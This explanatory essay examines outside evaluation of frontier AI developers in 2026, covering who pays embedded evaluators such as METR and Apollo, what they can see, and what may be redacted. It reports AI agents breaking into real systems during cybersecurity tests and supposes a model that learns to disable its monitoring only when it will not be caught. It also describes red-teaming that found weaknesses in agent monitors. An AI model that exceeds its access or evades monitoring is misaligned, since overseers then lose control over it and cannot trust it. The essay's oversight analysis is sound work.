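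OpenAI was still testing Astra's hacking ability about a week after it reorganised Preparedness. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) dates the tests behind the company's August 2026 warning to "the past few days". This is one encouraging sign that a tracked category can outlast a reorganisation, but the same people may have run those tests, so it doesn't show that the work could survive their departure.

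A stronger check would follow each test through a company's system cards for several years, recording every change in the test, the framework and the staff. If tests that a framework requires lasted longer than other tests after a team closed, that would be good evidence that frameworks help keep tests running.

California's SB 53 gives large developers another reason to keep testing, because the state can fine them up to $1 million for violating their own frameworks. What counts as a violation is still unclear, and a company can change its framework. The law does little for bias tests, since most frameworks don't cover discrimination.

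## Outside evaluators: who pays, what they see and what they may publish

A company can rewrite its safety framework or drop a test, and outsiders who can only query its finished models may never notice. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began bringing in embedded evaluators, outside assessors who have access to a developer's internal systems and staff, sometimes nearly as much as an employee has. Outsiders with this kind of access have found things they could not have found by querying a model. But the companies choose their own evaluators, decide how long they stay, and can remove confidential evidence from their reports.

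### Four separate questions

An evaluator's independence depends on who funds it, what it can see, who its staff are and what it may publish. People often call an evaluator independent because it takes no money from the developer, but an arrangement can do well on one of these criteria and badly on another.

Suppose a nonprofit uses its donors' money to examine a chatbot company's models, so the company can't threaten its income. If the company shows it only the results of tests the company picked, the nonprofit will miss whatever those tests missed. If some of the nonprofit's staff hope to work for the company, they may soften a criticism without being asked. And if the company can veto the report, the public may never hear what the nonprofit found. A consultancy that charges the company a large fee could be more independent than this nonprofit if its contract guaranteed full access and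 the right to publish.

Publication terms need the closest reading. An evaluator might conclude, for example, that a company's monitoring would miss a third of sabotage attempts by its own AI agents. If the company has a veto, it can stop the whole report. If it can only redact confidential details, it can hide how the attempts worked but has to let the conclusion stand, which readers must then take on trust.

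Better access can also lead to tighter publication terms, because an evaluator who has read the training records has to protect many company secrets that testing the model through an ordinary account would not reveal.

### Anthropic's terms

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on every frontier developer to give "ongoing, employee-like access to a team of embedded third-party evaluators" (quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). The evaluators would check whether a company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess its finished models and how it trains them. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who work alongside employees in some banks, and said Anthropic would start without waiting for other companies.

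Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving this access to staff of METR, the nonprofit that had investigated the Hugging Face breach for OpenAI. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything that bears on safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Evaluators are supposed to examine that material and tell the public what they conclude. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees received company equipment and workspace. The Japanese journalist 春夏冬 reported in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (2026) that they can use nearly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessment team.

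Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological threats, and with the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is an awkward fit because it also sells services built on Anthropic's models, so a damaging report could hurt its own sales. It is, however, much too large to depend on Anthropic.

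Anthropic's power over what METR publishes has varied between pieces of work. For a review that METR published on 20 October, Anthropic could veto the whole document or redact any part of it. METR had agreed to those terms before the October announcement. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) reports that Anthropic redacted nothing and METR changed no conclusions.

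Anthropic could redact any non-public information from a longer assessment published on 5 November. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk. METR could also disclose whether Anthropic had made redactions and whether any finding depended on them.

Under the new employee-like access, Anthropic has no veto over METR's risk analysis, 春夏冬 reported, but it can require METR to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes. Although Anthropic can no longer suppress METR's overall verdict on a risk, it can still remove the evidence others would need to check that verdict.

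### OpenAI's terms

Sam Altman pledged on 12 September that OpenAI would match Anthropic's offer. OpenAI signed agreements with the assessors METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce on 16 November. Under the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), assessors get "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what each project needs. These can include source code, training data, monitoring systems, conversations with staff, and checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved during training.

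Apollo, which studies whether models scheme against their developers, is sending six people for four months. They will examine four claims:

- OpenAI's training did not reward models for subversion.
- Strong tests do not draw subversion out of them.
- Models have not attempted it while OpenAI's staff were using them.
- OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind an attempt.

Apollo will publish two reports, which will include a list of questions it couldn't assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, even if that information is the evidence for a conclusion. It may not request a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

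Another rule covers what employees tell Apollo. Suppose an engineer mentions that a training run rewarded a model for hiding its reasoning. Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can confirm it another way, such as through the training records. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI against gossip and misunderstandings, but it could also let a company keep a true statement out of a report if no record of it exists.

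METR's first project at OpenAI concerns misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model tries tasks and is scored on each attempt. METR can examine monitoring data, checkpoints and records of the model's attempts from that run, and will set its own priorities within it. The two organisations have also provisionally agreed on a test of OpenAI's monitoring.

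Goodfire sells tools for examining the inside of models. Its main audience will be OpenAI's own researchers, although it also plans to publish findings. Mowshowitz compares this arrangement to contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

The table compares the 2026 arrangements with the clearest terms. One is a pilot that METR ran with several developers early in the year and described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

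| Arrangement | Payment | Access | Staffing | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's pilot with several developers, February to March | No fee; companies supplied tokens | Each company's most capable internal model, with its raw reasoning, and private data on its use | METR's own staff | Companies approved any non-public information and could leave without METR announcing it |
| METR's review of Anthropic's risk report, published 20 October | No fee | One internal report | Three METR authors | Anthropic could veto or redact it, and did neither |
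| METR's assessment of AI research at Anthropic, August to October | No fee; free tokens | Internal data and about 15 interviews, with limits on systems and unreleased models | The equivalent of two and a half full-time people | Anthropic could redact non-public information but left the main conclusions alone |
| METR's employee-like access at Anthropic, from October | No fee | Close to that of Anthropic's risk assessment team | Six METR employees, on Anthropic's premises | No veto over the risk analysis; Anthropic can require some redactions |
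| Apollo at OpenAI, from November | OpenAI supplies tools and computing power | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring records | Six people for four months | OpenAI may request redactions of confidential evidence, and must attest to most of what staff say |
| METR at OpenAI, from November | No fee | Records and checkpoints from one large training run | METR's own staff, who set the priorities | METR's general approach is to disclose redactions that matter to its findings |
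| Goodfire at OpenAI, from November | A commercial supplier of the tools it uses | The inside of OpenAI's models | Goodfire's researchers, working mainly for OpenAI's | Goodfire plans to publish findings as it goes |

No arrangement in the table does well in every column. METR at Anthropic has the best access but works at the company's discretion. Payment looks like METR's strongest point, since it says in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* that it accepts no compensation for this work, although it takes free tokens.

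### Why evaluators want to see a model before it is finished

Until recently, outside evaluators mostly tested models for safety shortly before release. OpenAI has supported independent tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4. METR has argued since January 2025 that testing before release is not enough, because a model can be dangerous while only the company is using it. OpenAI's agents, for instance, broke into Hugging Face's servers from inside a test.

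Training can also remove the evidence that a test would look for. Suppose a model tries to disable its monitoring in one of every 500 training tasks. The company penalises every attempt it catches, and the finished model never tries it in tests. Training may have removed the tendency, or it may have taught the model to disable monitoring only when it won't be caught. An evaluator who sees only the finished model can't easily tell which happened. One with the checkpoints and training records can see how often the attempts occurred, what the company penalised, and whether the remaining attempts became better hidden. Apollo Research's *Scheming research*, a list of the organisation's work, includes an article calling for outsiders to assess training runs.

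Tests of finished models are also becoming too easy. In June 2026, before the release of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, METR (2026) tested the model on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on what the model could do. METR judged that the model was roughly on trend, relying partly on a small amount of extra evidence from Anthropic.

Preparing for an outside review can reveal incidents that a company's own checks missed. In July, Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three cases in which Claude models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that in August, staff assembling transcripts to share with METR found some that the scan had missed, including a fourth incident. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others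 as serious.

METR says one of its employees spent three weeks in March 2026 attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents and found several new weaknesses. Staff from METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks doing the same at OpenAI, with a similar result. OpenAI says it has fixed the weaknesses that affected its working systems, but Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) notes that METR has not verified this.

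### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic periodically publishes a report arguing that the risks from its models are acceptable. METR reads a fuller internal version and publishes a review. In March, METR (2026) found that one report generally represented its evidence clearly. In May, METR (2026) concluded that another did not adequately support its case on automated research. Anthropic had relied on a survey about how its staff used a model, and METR thought the sample was too small and the questions too coarse to reveal much about the overall risk.

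The October review covered Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, misaligned models posed a low risk of catastrophe. Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that METR's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples in the internal version led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

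The examples stayed secret, but the public learned from the review that they were less reassuring than the published ones. It was a light review based only on Anthropic's own report, so METR could judge the argument but not look for evidence that Anthropic had left out.

A second review, in November, concerned how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic had written that the speed-up was significant "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the internal version gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated from the internal figures that one indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

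Both statements were technically compatible with the evidence, so an outsider without the internal version could not have objected. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk had been low in July but thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed, so the filing doesn't show that METR's review changed the company's mind.

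### The November assessment and its redactions

METR published the longer assessment alongside that second review. Its main measurement uses Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark scores into one number. That index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method, and it fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. METR guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, but called that judgement substantially uncertain.

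Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Bot Mutiny lists the kinds of material that METR saw but could not describe, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR published a table of what it could and could not discuss.

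The gaps matter because people disagree about the 80%. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that the true share is below half. He uses a simple model of research:

software progress ∝ (research labour)<sup>0.55</sup> × (computing power for experiments)<sup>0.45</sup>

If AI doubles the amount of work researchers can do but their computing power for experiments stays the same, progress speeds up by a factor of 2<sup>0.55</sup>, or about 1.46. If the company also doubles the computing power, the rate of progress doubles. The extra labour alone therefore accounts for about 46% of that increase. Tadepalli reasons that a company would have a strong incentive to buy more computing power for researchers who had become more productive.

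METR said it was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, but Tadepalli's argument is about the compute used for experiments. Anthropic knows how much its experiments used and could settle much of the question by publishing the figures.

A House of Commons committee has also tried to see the evidence, writing to Anthropic in late November about the redactions. On 4 December White (2026), who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, replied that the company could not provide the full report or the omitted information. She accepted that "this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called this a trade-off that Anthropic was still assessing. In the United States, the journalist Kelsey Piper has proposed that Congress subpoena the company, and *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) supports the idea.

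Anthropic also dropped part of the assessment midway, before METR had reached a conclusion on it. This was a planned check of how the company divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. It would have produced the kind of figure that outsiders lacked for checking OpenAI's 20% promise.

The assessment is not a fair test of employee-like access because METR started it in August, before Amodei's pledge. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) also notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models.

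### The case that METR can't hold Anthropic to account

In a September 2026 essay, Gyges answers the question in its title with a flat no. The essay came out a month before Anthropic announced its terms, but most of the objections still apply.

The most serious concern is about personal ties. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to recuse itself under the conflict-of-interest rules that accountants follow. METR also said that working relationships had affected some of its judgement calls in its early 2026 pilot. During the November assessment, one team member discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and declined it. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work.

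Gyges also traces METR's money. METR refuses cash from AI companies but accepts tokens, their main product, which can be worth a great deal. Its recent funding includes $10 million from a programme at the RAND Corporation, which Coefficient Giving had funded. Coefficient's main donors have invested in Anthropic, and Coefficient's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Gyges suspects that Coefficient expected the RAND money to reach METR but admits that this is unprovable. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, so the RAND grant is a modest part of its income. The larger problem, which would affect almost any safety nonprofit, is that many funders of safety research have a stake in AI companies.

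Gyges points out that METR has about 35 employees, few of whom evaluate models, while Anthropic has thousands. Six people can't follow everything such a company does, but they could investigate a few important questions well, as METR did with the equivalent of two and a half people in the November assessment.

The last objection is that Anthropic can end the arrangement whenever it likes, which a bank can't do with its supervisors. METR acknowledged in November that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies.

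METR's published work is some evidence against the charge that it is too close to AI companies to criticise them. It called one Anthropic report inadequate, said another did not support its own conclusion, and told readers how much Anthropic had removed. But in the reviews of the August report it agreed that the risk was low, so Anthropic had little reason to retaliate. A harder test will come when an evaluator concludes that a company should stop training a model worth billions of dollars.

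Amodei's comparison with bank supervision also leaves out that American bank examiners can order a bank to change what it does, while METR can't order Anthropic to do anything. METR can publish its conclusions, though, while bank examiners generally keep their findings confidential. METR has said in the past that it doesn't claim to audit companies or provide meaningful oversight.

Ajeya Cotra of METR, writing in a personal capacity in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), argues that talk of auditing is premature. Companies' safety claims are still too vague for anyone to verify, she says, and there is no settled method for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. She wants outside evaluators to produce new evidence and publish as much of it as they can, so that other companies can copy what works, independent scientists can form their own views, and everyone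 can judge the evaluator's work. By that standard, the November redactions most damaged the part of METR's work that she considers most valuable.

### The case against OpenAI's terms

Mowshowitz welcomes OpenAI's choice of assessors and the questions they will study, but says the agreements fall well short of what Altman promised in September. An employee can usually look around, follow up a rumour with another team and ask for a document nobody had mentioned, while OpenAI's assessors get the resources that OpenAI agrees their project needs. OpenAI says the agreements fulfil the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Mowshowitz finds that plausible but worries that the company is replacing Altman's stronger pledge with a weaker one. He also says former OpenAI safety researchers find the conditions unacceptable.

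One advantage of a narrow scope is that readers can tell what the evaluators examined. Apollo's four claims are specific enough to confirm or reject, and Apollo will list what it couldn't assess. METR has more freedom at Anthropic, but outsiders will find it harder to know what it didn't examine. OpenAI calls this a first phase, so a fair judgement depends partly on whether the next agreements give assessors more access.

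### Separating the payer from the evaluator

In all these arrangements the developer picks its evaluator. Financial auditing has had a similar problem for much longer, since companies choose and pay the firms that check their accounts. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other services. Enron collapsed the next year, after hiding debts that Andersen's audits failed to expose.

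Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Companies still pay their auditors, but independent directors, not managers, now hire them. The law bans audit firms from selling many other services to the companies they audit, and the lead partner must be replaced after five years. The act also created a board that inspects audit firms and gets most of its money from a compulsory fee on listed companies. An AI developer could adopt some of these rules now. Its board could choose the evaluator, and the evaluator's staff could agree not to take a job with the developer for a year or two.

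The best evidence for going further comes from an experiment on pollution in Gujarat, India, whose results Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan published in 2013. Factories there had to hire an auditor to measure their emissions. The researchers worked with the state regulator to change the rules for a random half of the factories. The regulator assigned these factories an auditor at random and paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central pool, and a second team repeated some of the measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more for accurate reports.

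Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in their smoke, when 59% actually did. Auditors under the new rules were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories they audited cut their pollution.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the payment and how much from the repeat measurements. It also concerned a quantity that any competent technician can measure, whereas two honest teams can disagree about whether a model is deceptive, as happened in the tests of Claude Opus 5. A repeat check would still be useful in AI if a second evaluator with the same access redid a random part of the first one's work.

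A comparable scheme for AI would charge every frontier developer a levy, and a separate body would use the money to assign evaluators. A developer could object to an evaluator with a conflict of interest but couldn't reject one for being critical. If the developers had combined revenue of $100 billion, a levy of 0.1% would raise $100 million a year, more than METR's recent commitments. The European Union already charges the largest online platforms a fee, capped at 0.05% of a company's worldwide net income, to cover the cost of supervising them.

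The body that assigns evaluators would need protection too. Credit rating agencies, which also take money from the companies they rate, gave high grades to many mortgage investments that failed in 2008. In 2010 the US Senate voted for a board that would assign agencies to some such investments, but the final law only ordered a study, and regulators never set up the board. If a government department assigns the evaluators, ministers can narrow the task, as they did when they removed bias from the remit of Britain's AI Security Institute. Few organisations have the skills to evaluate frontier models, so random assignment would often mean choosing between two or three candidates who all have friends at the companies.

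### What legislators have asked for

Some American legislators want states to license private verifiers, which supporters call independent verification organisations. Under the 2025 text of SB 813, a California bill by Senator Jerry McNerney, the state's attorney general would designate private bodies to certify AI models. Certification would be voluntary, and a certified developer later sued over an injury or property damage could use the certificate in its defence.

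This would give developers a reason to let verifiers in and give verifiers official standing. But developers would choose among competing verifiers, which would tend to reward the least demanding ones, as happened with the rating agencies. The state would have to inspect the verifiers' work and withdraw licences from those that were too lenient.

California legislators have twice proposed compulsory audits, but neither requirement became law. SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to hire an outside auditor every year from 2026, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. An early version of SB 53, the law that followed, required annual audits from 2030, but legislators removed the requirement before passing the bill. The final law requires large developers to describe how they use outside evaluators and disclose how far those evaluators were involved in assessing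 a new model, so a developer that used none could comply by saying so.

The European Union's voluntary 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI has stricter written requirements. Companies that sign it agree to have qualified outside evaluators test their most capable models, unless a model is similar to one already known to be safe or they can't find a suitable evaluator.

### Why bias is mostly missing

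The embedded evaluators of 2026 work almost entirely on catastrophic risk. OpenAI's first assessments cover alignment and safeguards. METR has studied misalignment and automated research at Anthropic, and SecureBio specialises in biological threats. The European code names four risks for every signatory: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. A developer could therefore satisfy its evaluators without an outsider asking about discrimination.

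The law requires some businesses that use AI to get bias audits. Since July 2023, New York City has required employers that rely on automated hiring software to get an independent bias audit every year and publish a summary. The auditor compares how often the software selects people of each sex and of each racial or ethnic group. The employer or the software's maker pays, and the auditor doesn't have to see how the software works.

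The law also lets employers decide whether their software plays a big enough part in hiring to be covered. Lucas Wright and colleagues checked the websites of 391 employers in early 2024 and found published audits for 18. Some of the others may not have used such software, but an outsider can't tell that from a website, so the law's effect is almost impossible to measure.

Embedded evaluators could fill some of this gap without new powers. A team with METR's access at Anthropic could ask to see bias tests that the company ran but never published, and check whether it had stopped running any. With suitable privacy protection, the team could also use records of real conversations to see how often employers ask Claude to compare job applicants, then run the name test on the kinds of request those employers send. EconoTimes quotes Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, as saying that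 expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. To evaluate bias, a developer would need to invite people who know how discrimination works in hiring or medicine. None of the evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have named specialises in that.
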